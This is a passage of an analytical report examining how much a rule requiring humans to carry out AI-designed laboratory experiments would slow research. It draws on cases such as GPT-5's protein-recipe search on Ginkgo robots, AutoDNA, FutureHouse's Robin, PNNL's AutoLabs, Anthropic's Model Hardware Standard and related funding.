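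Much of the saving also came from ingredients that GPT-5 wasn't varying. Olsen's mixture, at $698 per gram of protein, costs $1,676 per litre. The cheapest new mixture costs about $1,283 per litre, or $393 less. All the reagents in a litre of Olsen's mixture cost $143, so at least $250 of the saving must come from using less lysate and DNA. The standard robotic workflow put fixed amounts of both into every well, and these were smaller than Olsen's. The new recipe still contributed to the saving, because it made 27% more protein per litre from less lysate and DNA.

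The $422 figure, which the team compared with Olsen's result, comes from reactions that people set up by hand in small tubes after the robots had searched for recipes in 384-well plates. Cell-free reactions need oxygen, and the wells of these plates let in much less of it than a tube does. Olsen's recipe makes about 2.4 grams of protein per litre in tubes but only about 0.25 in plates, and the record-setting recipe makes 3.0 grams in tubes and 0.29 in plates. Another of the new recipes did much better in plates, at 0.72 grams, so part of what the project discovered was how to do this chemistry in a format that suits robots.

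Finally, the teams used their time differently. Olsen and colleagues used their recipe to make more than 20 proteins and sent it to two other universities, where yields came within about 9% of their own. The robotic project's team tried one of its recipes on 12 other proteins and detected nine. Counting recipes per month leaves out the human-run project's extra checking, which other laboratories need before they can rely on a result.

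Michael Jewett, whose laboratory produced the earlier record, told Scientific American that the robotic result was "a pretty big deal". It showed that a language model could run a long series of valid experiments. Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one, GPT-5 made a unit conversion error, and the robots filled the wells with little besides glucose and ribose, which couldn't make any protein. A technician might have questioned that plate before it was wasted, a small example of the benefit that supporters of human execution hope for.

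### AutoDNA and the gain from scheduling

AutoDNA, the laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, offers a comparison of results rather than speed. Its creators published their work in *Nature* in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work* (2026) reports that the system, which coordinates more than 20 types of instruments, achieved DNA synthesis yields comparable to expert-optimised ones.

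The longest demonstration stored digital data in DNA. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026) reports that the system took 11,382 hardware operations to encode the data, make the DNA, preserve it, sequence it and decode the result. The recovered data matched the original. An earlier preprint about the same system, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gave a figure of more than 9,300 steps.

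Completing that many operations suggests that robots needn't fail so often that they lose their advantage in speed, at least in this kind of work. However, AutoDNA handled only nucleic acids, and Turner notes that its demonstrations involved no cells or animals. We also can't infer from the number of operations how long a person would take. At half a minute of human work per operation, the cycle would take about 95 hours at the bench, but many machine operations have no human equivalent, and a person with a multichannel pipette can do several at once.

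The reported speed-up comes from scheduling. When AutoDNA ran several protocols concurrently, it finished them 3.2 times as fast. Suppose, for example, that three protocols each need one hour of pipetting followed by five hours of incubation. Run one after another, they take 18 hours. If the machine starts the second while the first is incubating, and the third right after that, all three are done in eight hours, which is 2.25 times as fast. The pipetting is no quicker, and the first result still arrives after six hours.

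Competent technicians already do other tasks while they wait for a step to finish, and software could plan a person's day as well as a robot's. Robots have an advantage when a step must be done at three in the morning, or when too many protocols overlap for people to keep track of. Otherwise, a laboratory where people carry out the experiments could capture much of the gain from scheduling, so the 3.2-fold figure shouldn't count as part of the slowdown caused by the safeguard.

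### What the acceleration factor measures

Researchers who build autonomous laboratories often measure their performance with an acceleration factor. They pick a target, such as a material of a certain strength, and count how many experiments it takes to reach it with the laboratory's software choosing the experiments. Then they count how many it takes with a simpler strategy, usually choosing at random:

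acceleration factor = experiments needed with the reference strategy / experiments needed with the software

If random choice needs 60 experiments and the software needs 10, the factor is 6. *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, a 2025 review by Adesiji and colleagues, found the same median factor in the literature, although individual results vary widely.

The acceleration factor measures how well the software chooses experiments, so a factor of six does not mean that an autonomous laboratory is six times as fast as a human one. The formula does not include how long experiments take. With the same software, a laboratory whose robots need a minute per experiment would get the same factor as one whose technicians need a day. People at the bench can follow the software's choices just as robots can.

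The software may therefore affect speed more than the robots do. Suppose human execution makes each cycle twice as long, as in the invented cell laboratory. If software cuts the number of consecutive cycles by a factor of six, a human-run laboratory that uses it will finish three times as fast as a robotic laboratory that chooses experiments at random. A competitor with both the robots and the software would still be twice as fast as the human-run laboratory.

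A factor of 6 probably overstates the benefit to a good laboratory, because no experienced chemist chooses at random. Olsen and colleagues found that no computational tool was better than all the others, and concluded that computer predictions with a fixed set of ingredients weren't enough to reach high yields. They also had to add and remove ingredients based on their own knowledge. An acceleration factor can't be calculated for the GPT-5 project, because nobody ran a second search on the same robots with random or conventional choices. The team had another language model grade GPT-5's designs before testing, but couldn't establish that the higher-graded designs were better.

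### Whether AI can make human hands more productive

AI might also help people do the bench work, which could reduce how much the safeguard slows research. If a model could coach beginners through a difficult protocol, a laboratory could hire from a much larger pool and would spend less time waiting for a skilled technician.

The best test of this is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the AI group (about four of 77 people) and 6.6% of the internet group (about five of 76).

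Coaching by mid-2025 models clearly didn't turn most beginners into competent technicians, but too few people succeeded in either group to tell whether it had a smaller effect. A rough 95% confidence interval calculated from these counts runs from a fall in the success rate of more than three-quarters to nearly a tripling. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, though that could be chance.

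Models have improved a great deal since then, and no comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. The trial also used novices, which made it a harder test than most laboratories would need AI to pass. A company that had to have people do its lab work would employ trained technicians, and the trial didn't test whether AI could help them set up experiments faster or with fewer errors.

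Requiring humans to carry out experiments helps prevent misuse partly because few people have the necessary laboratory skills, so someone with a dangerous design still has to find a person able to execute it. An AI that could coach anyone through the work would reduce the delay from this safeguard, but would also make it less of an obstacle to misuse.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies isolates the effect of replacing human hands with robotic ones. The two protein projects had different goals and differed in their starting recipes, lysate, DNA, reaction vessels and method of choosing experiments. AutoDNA's scheduling result concerns the order of the work, the acceleration factor does not measure time, and people did the work in both groups of Hong's trial.

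A proper comparison would use one AI system to design every experiment and then assign each batch at random to technicians or robots. Both would use the same plates and stock solutions. The researchers would record when each design was ready, when bench work began and ended, when incubation finished, and whether anyone had to repeat the experiment. They would also have to count the hours people spent preparing and repairing the robots, because leaving out that work would make the robots seem faster than they were.

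A trial would also need to vary batch size, because using only large batches would favour the robots and using only small ones would favour people. The protein projects suggest that people lose little time on 29 recipes but a great deal on 5,000, unless the laboratory hires more staff. Even if the trial were well designed, its results would apply only to the type of experiment it used.

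## Which human tasks remain in working laboratories

Without a controlled comparison, the best evidence on hands-on time comes from laboratories where AI already does most of the thinking. Their published methods show which tasks people still do and how long some of the steps take.

### Where people do every experiment

People did all the experiments for Robin, FutureHouse's system that looks for new uses for existing drugs, but had almost no other role. AI chose the hypotheses, the laboratory tests and the statistical analyses. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) described the work in detail a year before *Nature* published it in May 2026.

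The team gave Robin the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which gradually destroys central vision. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease. The one it ranked highest involves a layer of cells behind the retina that swallow the worn-out tips of light-sensing cells. Robin suggested looking for drugs that make this layer swallow more. It then reviewed about 400 further papers and proposed and ranked 30 existing drugs.

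People then tested the best of these, and Robin used the results to draw up a second list, from which people tested ten more. Ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan, performed best. Ghareeb and colleagues write that they tested the top five candidates in the first round, but FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), gives the number as ten. The methods section of Ghareeb and colleagues' paper lists 21 compounds, two of which the team used in combination. That makes 20 treatments, which fits two rounds of ten better than a round of five followed by a round of ten.

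The researchers also changed Robin's plan. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fluorescent fragments of light-sensing cells, the material they clear away in the eye, but the researchers used beads because those were available. Beads show whether a drug makes the cells swallow more, but not whether the cells would swallow more of the material that matters in the disease. Robin also wrote only outlines of experiments, so scientists had to work out the exact protocols.

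People also checked the results, and in one case they found a much smaller effect than the AI did. Robin's analysis software found that ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Both analyses indicated that the drug worked, but a laboratory deciding whether to fund a follow-up would want to know which figure was right.

Ghareeb and colleagues give times for the biological steps but not for the bench work. The cells grew until they covered the bottom of the wells, then matured for seven more days. On the day of the test, they spent one hour with the drug and three more with the beads. If the bench work took a person eight hours (an invented figure), the cycle from the start of the seven days would last 180 hours. An infinitely fast robot would cut it to 172 hours, so the slowdown factor would be only 1.05.

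But the cells can be grown before the AI chooses a drug, and a laboratory could start a new plate every day so that mature cells were always ready. The wait after each choice would then fall to 12 hours with a person and four with a perfect robot, and the slowdown factor would rise to 3. Process time protects the safeguard only when it falls between one decision and the next, and good planning can move some of it ahead of the decision.

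Supplies are harder to prepare in advance, because nobody knows which ones the AI's experiments will need. Robin's 21 compounds came from nine companies and one donor. An order that takes a week to arrive delays a robot as much as a person.

Rodriques and colleagues report that the project took two and a half months from the first idea for Robin to the submission of the paper. That includes building the software, so it can't be used as the time for one research cycle. It does show that a small team relying on human lab work can complete two rounds of drug testing and a follow-up study of gene activity in less than three months.

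### Where robots do most of the work

At Chalmers, robots did most of the bench work in the yeast project. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) lists the tasks left for people: preparing stock solutions, occasionally carrying plates between machines, moving scripts and data between computers that weren't on the same network, and reviewing each proposed experiment for safety.

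They also made the reference samples that keep the mass spectrometer's measurements comparable over time. They grew yeast overnight, killed it in very cold methanol, poured boiling ethanol over the cells and shook them. Although the laboratory was highly automated, these hand-prepared samples made up 336 of the 976 that went through the instrument, or about a third.

The robots grew the yeast for 20 hours per run. The human tasks all seem short by comparison, although Brunnsåker and colleagues don't report how long they took. One batch of stock solution can serve many experiments. Carrying a plate takes minutes if someone is there to do it, but a plate that is ready at night could wait ten hours for someone to move it.

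The researchers think they could in principle eliminate all these jobs. Better laboratory layouts or custom robots could replace the manual plate transfers, and more AI agents could check experiments against chemical safety databases, though the researchers say this is still under active development. The safety review was the only human task in which somebody decided whether an experiment should go ahead. If a laboratory automated the review but kept the plate-carrying, it would still need people every day, but they would have little influence over the research.

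The laboratory's supplies also shaped the research here. When one prediction failed, software ranked the small molecules in the yeast that might explain the result. The next experiment used aminoadipate, the highest-ranked compound that the laboratory had in stock. It partly protected the yeast from formic acid, as predicted.

### How a queue of untested ideas forms

The Chalmers software generated 1,933 hypotheses. The researchers limited themselves to five amino acids and checked eight hypotheses, seven with new experiments and one with data they already had. The earlier results led them to add the aminoadipate test. Testing the remaining 1,925 hypotheses one at a time would take 38,500 hours of yeast growth, or 4.4 years without a break. Ten incubators in parallel could finish in a little over five months if the rest of the laboratory kept up.

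A queue like this grows whenever ideas arrive faster than a laboratory can test them. If an AI produces λ ideas a week and the laboratory tests μ of them, then after t weeks the backlog is (λ − μ) × t and the laboratory has tested μ/λ of the ideas. With 30 ideas and ten tests a week, two-thirds go untested. Tripling the tests would stop the backlog growing, but only until the AI produced more ideas, which it can easily do.

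In *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, Hur and Lee (2026) say that physical experiments limit the speed of AI-run science. They propose using quick measurements where these predict slow ones well, and saving expensive instruments for uncertain cases. For example, a metal's hardness can be used to estimate its strength. They haven't yet reported results. Technicians could use the same method, so it would help human-run laboratories too.

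Chalmers had a long queue even though robots did most of the work, so a queue doesn't prove that human labor is the bottleneck. Nor does it show that automation would be worthwhile, which depends on how good the untested ideas are. Suppose the ten best-ranked of 30 drugs each have a 5% chance of working and the other 20 each have a 1% chance. Testing the top ten yields 0.5 successes on average and testing all 30 yields 0.7, so tripling the work produces only 40% more successes. If the ranking were no better than chance, tripling the work would produce three times as many.

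Robin's developers compared its ranking with the judgement of experts, and on average 7.25 of its top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten. However, Robin and the experts could both be wrong about which drugs work. A reader commenting on Blekhman's essay suggests checking this by testing two or three low-ranked drugs alongside the top-ranked ones each time and comparing how often each group succeeds. The results would help a laboratory decide whether to buy robots or keep using technicians to test a short list.

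### Reducing the time experiments wait for people

Capable, a San Francisco start-up, claims to go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours, and Blekhman discusses how. AI drug design is one of the platform's six modules. Four others make the compounds quickly, check their quality, and test them in cells and in mice. The sixth is the computing infrastructure for machine learning. To save time, Capable built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance, and kept veterinarians and animal researchers on standby.

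Much of the gain came from reorganising the laboratory. Advance approval removes paperwork from the cycle and standby staff remove the wait for an available worker, and neither change requires a robot. Some results still take longer than the 24 hours, since a mouse with a slow disease needs weeks or months to get better or worse, but a day may be enough to find out whether a drug reached the right organ.

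A job advertisement from Capable Labs, which appears to be the same company, gives an idea of how much skilled manual work such a laboratory needs. The person hired will inject mice by several routes, perform surgery, place electrodes to record brain activity, and collect blood and tissue from organs including the liver, brain and heart. They will also analyse the data and decide what to test next.

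The job pays $105,000 to $155,000 a year plus equity. Covering one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. At the middle of the salary range, standby would cost roughly $546,000 a year before benefits. A well-funded company could pay this to keep human execution from slowing it down overnight, but a university group probably couldn't.

Capable doesn't intend to stop there. It is hiring engineers to bring in liquid-handling machines and robotic arms.

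### Telling a robot what to do

Laboratory robots take human time to set up. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington State, researchers studying battery materials use a machine called Big Kahuna, which mixes, heats, stirs and filters samples. PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) reports that the machine can run five to ten times as many experiments as would be practical by hand. But setting up a new experiment can take weeks, because a scientist who knows the chemistry has to work out the steps with an engineer who knows the machine.

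Those weeks matter most for small jobs. Suppose a person needs one day per experiment and Big Kahuna needs a fifth of a day after a set-up of three weeks, or 15 working days. For a single experiment, the person finishes in one day and the robot in 15.2. The robot finishes sooner only if the job has at least 19 experiments. A rule requiring human execution would not slow smaller jobs, because people already do them faster.

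In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2025) tried to shorten the set-up with AI agents that turn a plain-language request into instructions for the machine. If such a system cut the set-up in the example above to one day, the robot would be ahead by the second experiment. A shorter set-up could change the economics of laboratory work more than a faster robotic arm would.

The team wrote five experiments to test AutoLabs, increasing in difficulty from mixing naphthalene with methanol to a timed reaction across several plates. According to PNNL, the software translated all five into steps for Big Kahuna, but R&D World reports that the robot fully executed only two. R&D World also reports that, with the final version of the software, instructions for the first four experiments loaded every time and the fifth had occasional problems. A machine can load instructions without completing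 the experiment, so the two completed experiments are a better guide to how much work people could hand over.

Human help improved the translations only when it came from an expert. An experienced systems engineer working with AutoLabs got much better results than the software alone, while non-experts who answered its questions made the results worse. Even the engineer overlooked some mistakes, including omitted stirring commands and an unintended delay that ruined the timing of one experiment.

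These mistakes are relevant to whether people should approve plans or do the lab work themselves. The engineer read the instructions but didn't notice that stirring was missing. Someone doing the work by hand would probably have noticed that the vial wasn't being stirred. However, PNNL's robots would repeat a corrected protocol the same way every time, which a technician might not.

### Rare and delicate procedures

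Even with instant set-up, a robot can do only what its hardware allows. Carroll, who told the story of the coconut, argues that automation will spread one task at a time, beginning with tests that laboratories run in huge numbers. Most kinds of laboratory work are in what he calls the long tail, the many procedures that each come up rarely. He expects robots to take these over around the time they can do the work of plumbers, electricians and mechanics, or later.

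His own doctorate included both kinds of work. He cloned genes and produced proteins, which machines can now do at scale, but he also froze samples under high pressure for electron microscopy, crossed plants, examined living plant cells under a confocal microscope and measured fabric dyes. He says that if a machine had done all his cloning, he would have spent the time at the microscope.

This is a variant of Amdahl's law in which the worker moves to whichever step remains slow. It suggests that human bench work could survive for a long time without any rule to protect it. It also suggests that a laboratory can automate its most frequent procedure and still wait for people, if every project includes one of the many less common procedures still done by hand. Capable's mouse surgery may be one of these.

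Carroll's evidence is his own experience, mostly with plants, and he doesn't estimate how much time the long tail takes up. He carefully frames his prediction as one about the order in which tasks will be automated, and notes that predictions about what AI can't do have a poor record.

Several groups are trying to make rare tasks cheaper to automate. *AgentChemist* (2026), for example, describes a robot that plans its steps, monitors the reaction and adapts, without needing a specially built laboratory. The robot weighed out solids and performed titrations, which involve adding one solution to another until a reaction is complete. It worked for up to eight hours without human help.

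In *Experiment-as-Code Labs*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe software that connects AI to laboratory instruments. Equipment makers use different commands. One centrifuge takes its speed in revolutions per minute and another takes the force on the sample, and converting between them requires the dimensions of the rotor. In their system, a scientist or AI agent describes an experiment, and software checks it for safety and translates it into commands for each device. They used the system to run an experiment in a battery laboratory at the University of Michigan and report that it substantially reduced human effort, but they don't give a figure in hours.

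If this works widely, many procedures that are now repeated too rarely to justify automation will become worth automating. However, titration and weighing are among the most routine jobs in chemistry, quite unlike operating on a mouse or finding a fresh coconut. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that turning an AI's design into a workable procedure, and checking it, still usually takes a lot of manual effort. So far, the reply to Carroll is stronger for tasks that a robot can physically do but nobody has programmed it to do than for tasks that need dexterity.

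Rare procedures could also decline without being automated. Carroll thinks projects that rely on them have become harder to fund because executives and funders like large datasets, which are easy to explain and to defend as an asset. Automation makes projects that produce such datasets even more attractive. A laboratory that kept using people to do its experiments might therefore lose funding to a rival that studies different questions, even if no robot could do its work faster.

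### Why cheap junior labour slowed automation

Laboratories have been able to buy liquid-handling robots for decades, yet doctoral students still spend much of their time pipetting. One plausible reason is that students are cheap and can do almost any laboratory task. A pipetting robot only pipettes, while a student can also feed the cells, repair a leaking tube and take the samples to the microscope in the same afternoon.

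Some invented numbers show how this discourages a purchase. A robot that costs $300,000, lasts five years and needs $30,000 of maintenance a year costs $90,000 a year in total. A student costs the laboratory $50,000 a year and spends a quarter of the working week pipetting, so the pipetting costs $12,500. The robot has to replace the pipetting of about seven students to pay for itself, and many groups don't have seven students who need the same robot. If the pipetting is done by company scientists paid $130,000 a year, the robot has to replace the pipetting of about three.

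University budgets reinforce this. Universities exist partly to train students, who learn by doing experiments, so a professor who automates bench work still has students to train and pay. Funders may cover a student's stipend but not an expensive machine. It is hard to say how many years all this has delayed automation, since robots were also unreliable and awkward to program for much of that time.

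AI could initially give students more time for bench work. If a student works 40 hours a week, ten of them at the bench, and AI takes over 15 hours of reading and analysis, the student could spend 25 hours at the bench. The laboratory would get two and a half times as much bench labour for the same stipend. The group would then have less need for a robot, at least until its AI proposed more good experiments than the student could run in the extra time.

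Low pay keeps humans running experiments only as long as delays matter little. Once a week's delay could lose a company a patent, the company will weigh the price of a robot against the value of the patent rather than against a student's stipend. Cheap labour also makes it harder to rely on people at the bench to refuse dangerous work. A doctoral student depends on a supervisor for a degree, a reference and often a visa, and so is in a weak position to stop an experiment.

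### How much time people spend at the bench

How much human execution slows research depends mainly on the share of the research cycle that is hands-on work, and there don't seem to be good measurements of that share. A useful study would follow bench scientists through complete cycles and record when they were working, when the experiment was on hold until they could get to it, and when everyone was waiting for a biological process to finish. General surveys of how scientists spend their week wouldn't be enough, because an hour of bench work may delay an experiment by an hour, by a weekend, or not at all.

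Each published case gives only part of the timing. Robin's developers timed the incubations, the Chalmers researchers timed the yeast growth, and PNNL gives the set-up time in "weeks". Olsen and colleagues' figure of 175 hours of bench work comes closest to a proper measurement, but it leaves out waiting time. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), a preprint review, describes the whole loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal".

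By Amdahl's law, human execution makes the cycle at most 1.25 times as long if hands-on work takes up 20% of it, but up to five times as long if it takes up 80%. Both shares are plausible for some kind of laboratory, and a competitor could tolerate the first slowdown much more easily than the second.

A laboratory could measure its own share fairly easily. Robots already log the time of every step, and technicians could scan a barcode when they pick up a plate and again when they put it down. After a few months, the laboratory could use these records to separate time spent working from time spent waiting.

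## What companies and governments are paying for

Hardly any laboratories have published time records showing how much human bench work delays them, so spending has to serve as less direct evidence. If waiting for technicians is expensive, laboratories should be willing to pay a lot to avoid it, and those that have paid would probably resist a rule that made them return to human bench work. But people also buy robots for reasons unrelated to speed, and investors put money into many companies that fail. The amounts therefore matter less than who is paying, what they hope to get, and whether they have got it yet.

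### Ginkgo's bet on ending bench work

Ginkgo Bioworks, whose robots ran GPT-5's protein experiments, has staked its future on replacing people at the bench with machines. Its founders planned this from the start, but according to NPR, they bought equipment on eBay and couldn't raise venture capital until interest in AI took off. In Ginkgo Bioworks' *DNA Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Jason Kelly presented autonomous laboratories as the company's technological focus for the year. Ginkgo now sells robotic carts that house laboratory instruments, and it runs experiments for customers on Nebula, its own installation of more than 100 such carts in Boston.

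On an August investor call (Ginkgo Bioworks, 2026), Kelly compared the company's autonomous laboratory to a driverless taxi, which can go anywhere without a driver. A subway is automated but stops only at fixed stations, and an ordinary car can go anywhere but needs a driver. If Ginkgo achieves the taxi's flexibility, its machines could take over some of the rarely used procedures that Carroll expects people to keep doing for a long time.

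The financial results are much weaker than the ambition. Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $20 million, down 48% from a year earlier, and attributed most of the fall to programmes it had cut while restructuring. Third-quarter revenue was $28 million, down 6% from a year earlier, and the company lost $41 million from continuing operations (Ginkgo Bioworks, 2026). It had $285 million in cash and securities and was using $27 million a quarter, so at that rate the money would last about two and a half years.

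In the second quarter, Ginkgo also spent $14 million on leased space it wasn't occupying, equal to about 70% of its revenue. The leases suggest that the company once expected far more business than it got, though they don't show whether its robots are idle. The statement that more than 100 robots can work around the clock describes their capacity, not how many hours they actually work.

Ginkgo's sales suggest some demand. The company sold an autonomous laboratory to the drugmaker Novo for a new research site in Massachusetts. In the third quarter it also signed 22 customers, 20 of them new to the company, for tests of how a body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a drug. In August, Ginkgo advertised this service as ten times cheaper than the same service from WuXi AppTec, a large Chinese contractor. By November it was advertising the service as "orders of magnitude cheaper", which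 would literally mean at least a hundred times cheaper.

Neither announcement included a price list. Even a low price wouldn't prove that robots do the work cheaply, because a company trying to win new customers may charge less than its costs. Ginkgo's operating expenses in the second quarter were $79 million, or almost four dollars for every dollar of revenue. Much of that paid for research and development, so the service itself may well be profitable.

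Zymergen, an older Californian company that used robots and software to engineer microbes, raised about $500 million when it went public in 2021. Within months it announced that its first product, a film for electronic displays, wouldn't bring in the expected revenue. Ginkgo bought Zymergen in 2022, and Zymergen filed for bankruptcy the following year. Its problem was largely a shortage of customers, which faster experiments wouldn't have solved.

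### Start-ups that want data as well as speed

Investors have been much more willing to fund newer companies that combine robots with their own AI models. One of them, Lila Sciences, runs its own autonomous laboratories. Reuters' *Amazon taps AI startup Lila Sciences to find new materials* reports that Lila raised $115 million in October 2025 at a valuation above $1.3 billion. By December 2026 it was expanding into a larger facility and, according to a person with direct knowledge, negotiating another round at a much higher valuation.

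Amazon plans to spend up to $100 million on Lila's laboratories. It wants to find low-carbon fuels, heat-sealable packaging coatings, ways to cool data centres with less energy, and the tiny flaws in materials that cause errors in quantum computers. The deal is better evidence than an investment round because Amazon wants the materials and first saw the system work in a trial. However, Lila's own chief executive, Geoffrey von Maltzahn, told Reuters that the trial's speed had impressed Amazon's staff. Amazon also intends to offer Lila's technology through its cloud business from the second half of 2027, so it is a sales partner as well as a customer.

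In an undated interview with Brodsky in *The scientific sprint*, von Maltzahn predicted that the winning companies would be those that run the best experiments "at the largest scale and fastest speed". He said that Lila had taken four months to find new catalysts for making hydrogen, a task that experts had estimated would take a decade. That would be a thirtyfold acceleration. *The convergent laboratory* (Huerta, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a commentary whose co-authors include employees of Lila and the chipmaker Nvidia, reports that a university team's search for another catalyst took five weeks instead of an estimated 60.

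In both cases the slower figure is an estimate, because nobody ran the conventional search alongside the automated one. In the university example, robots made the metal powders and the equipment tested 30 catalysts in two hours, but chemists inspected the machine-learning model and corrected its assumptions as the search went on. Huerta and colleagues consider this combination more important than automation alone. The twelvefold gain therefore does not come entirely from replacing human lab work with robots.

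Periodic Labs, which aims to discover a high-temperature superconductor, is at an earlier stage. Liam Fedus, formerly of OpenAI, and Ekin Doğuş Çubuk, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded it in 2025. ETCentric's *AI Startup Periodic Labs Raises $300M for Scientific Research* describes a makeshift site in San Francisco and plans for a dedicated laboratory in Menlo Park, where robots would run experiments on a very large scale. Researchers would guide the work at first, in the hope that the AI would learn to direct similar experiments itself. According to Contrary Research, the first laboratory makes new materials by mixing and grinding powders, and Periodic Labs had 64 employees in September 2026.

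Periodic's funding is less clear. Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that advised the company, confirms a $300 million seed round, an enormous sum for a first round of funding. The headline of gentic.news' *Periodic Labs Hits $7.5B Valuation, Raises $500M for AI Science* treats a second round as complete, but the article, citing Forbes, says only that Periodic was raising the money. Contrary Research's September entry still listed just the first $300 million. Even if the second round closed, a valuation of more than $100 million per employee would reflect investors' hopes and be very little evidence of what the laboratory can do. Maginative's *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an “AI scientist”* notes that critics doubt the real-world usefulness of AI-suggested materials.

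Periodic wants a laboratory partly because its founders think AI companies have used up the useful training data on the internet. Experiments produce new data that nobody else has. Kevin Weil, the former head of OpenAI's science unit, makes the same argument for his start-up, Warp Sciences. *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Warp has about 20 staff and is building a fully automated laboratory to make variants of promising drug molecules. To train its models, Warp will have chemists wear cameras and pressure-sensing gloves during experiments.

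A chemist wearing those gloves at Warp does the experiment by hand, as the safeguard would require, but also helps teach a model how to replace chemists. A rule forbidding robots from carrying out AI-designed experiments wouldn't stop companies from making such recordings, and the more human work they recorded, the easier it might become to automate that work once the rule lapsed.

Leash Biosciences sells training data in another form. *ИИ-учёных будут обучать на 44 млрд результатов реальных экспериментов* (2026) reports that the company raised $11 million after testing 6.3 million molecules against almost 1,000 proteins, producing more than 44 billion measurements. In October 2026 it released Minos, a set of virtual environments built from real laboratory results. AI agents ran about 100,000 sequences of experiments in these environments in six weeks, or some 2,400 a day. The agents often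 chose unpromising experiments and didn't always change their approach when results contradicted their predictions.

An AI can use recorded results to practise choosing experiments without waiting for anyone to run them, so a human-execution rule wouldn't slow this kind of training. But recorded data only cover experiments that someone has already run, so the AI still needs a laboratory to test anything new.

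### Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard

A laboratory that already owns robots may still depend on people because its machines can't communicate with one another. Anthropic, which runs its own biology experiments with human scientists, is trying to remove that obstacle for other laboratories. On 27 August 2026 it released the Model Hardware Standard (MHS) as a research preview (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*). It developed the standard with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia, and says the standard will work with any company's AI models.

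Anthropic's announcement explains how a laboratory would use it:

1. The laboratory gives each device a driver, a piece of software that translates between the computer and the machine. Every driver uses the same simple commands, such as "read" to get a temperature and "write" to set one.
2. Someone adds what the code doesn't reveal, such as the weight of a robotic arm. Much of this information is usually in paper manuals or in the heads of experienced staff. Users can write it as tags in ordinary language or let an AI agent interview them.
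3. From these tags, the driver produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, which settings an agent can change and which safety limits will apply.
4. The agent reads the file and operates the device through a command line, through code, or through the Model Context Protocol, an existing standard for connecting AI to software.
5. The agent can then run several devices in sequence, watch the results and adjust the settings. For steps that are very long or too fast for it to reason about, it writes a script that the machines follow by themselves.

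During testing, Claude used the last of these steps to align a laser. It moved the laser, checked the beam through a camera, and repeated this until it had learned what each adjustment did. It then wrote a script that did the alignment with one command.

Anthropic says that connecting a laboratory's equipment usually takes weeks or months and that MHS reduces this to hours or minutes. This could make a large difference for small jobs. In the earlier example based on the battery laboratory at PNNL, a robot that took 15 days to set up finished sooner than a person only if there were at least 19 experiments. If set-up took an hour, the robot would finish sooner even on a single experiment. That is the most favourable case, because a person or an AI also has to work out a protocol that the machines can follow.

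The pilots ran in working laboratories, but Anthropic selected and reported them. Carnegie Mellon researchers used one agent to control devices on three incompatible computers, and measured the effect of different doses about three times faster than before. The earlier method may have been slower automation rather than human pipetting, so the speedup doesn't measure how much the safeguard would slow research. At QuEra, which builds quantum computers, an agent developed a controller that restores a laser to the required frequency without human help 99.3% of the time. A scientist at Janelia used MHS to coordinate a microscope system that had needed seven separate programs.

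In the pilot at the drug company Genentech, Claude coordinated a robotic arm, a liquid handler and a plate reader to measure the amount of protein in samples. *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Claude mistook errors caused by bubbles for software failures, and that its first response produced more foam. Human experts had to explain that the problem was physical. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight.

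The safety limits in the reference file can stop an agent from overheating a sample or moving an arm too far, but they don't provide the safeguard that supporters of human execution want, because a dangerous experiment may stay within every limit. Anthropic plans further safety evaluations and stronger protections against misuse before it makes the standard open source. Its announcement doesn't require a person to approve each experiment, and one stated aim is to make round-the-clock autonomous work easier.

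MHS therefore makes it easier for laboratories to stop having people carry out experiments. Some keep people at the bench only because connecting the machines is a nuisance, and MHS would remove that reason. They would still have to buy the machines. MHS also doesn't yet work with equipment that lacks a programmable interface, though Anthropic is working with manufacturers to add drivers to such devices.

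### Government programmes

American public money for autonomous laboratories has grown quickly. The largest programme is the Genesis Mission, through which the Department of Energy is bringing AI into science. Ginkgo Bioworks lists these sums in its 2026 results:

| Programme or project | Amount | Purpose or connection with robotic laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | $5 billion | AI for science, including autonomous laboratories |
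| X-Labs | $1.5 billion | Ginkgo is providing access to Nebula |
| National Science Foundation test bed | About $400 million | A national network of laboratories that scientists can use remotely |
| Pacific Northwest National Laboratory | $47 million | An autonomous laboratory with 97 instruments |
| ARPA-H, a health research agency | Up to $17.5 million | Robotic carts for making RNA medicines |

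These amounts overlap, so adding them would be misleading. The expansion at PNNL, for example, falls under the Genesis Mission. Much of the money will go to projects without robots. Valency (2026) describes a Genesis project at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in which AI agents help people review an archive of nuclear power research for security. The $47 million laboratory is less than 1% of the $5 billion that Ginkgo attributes to the mission.

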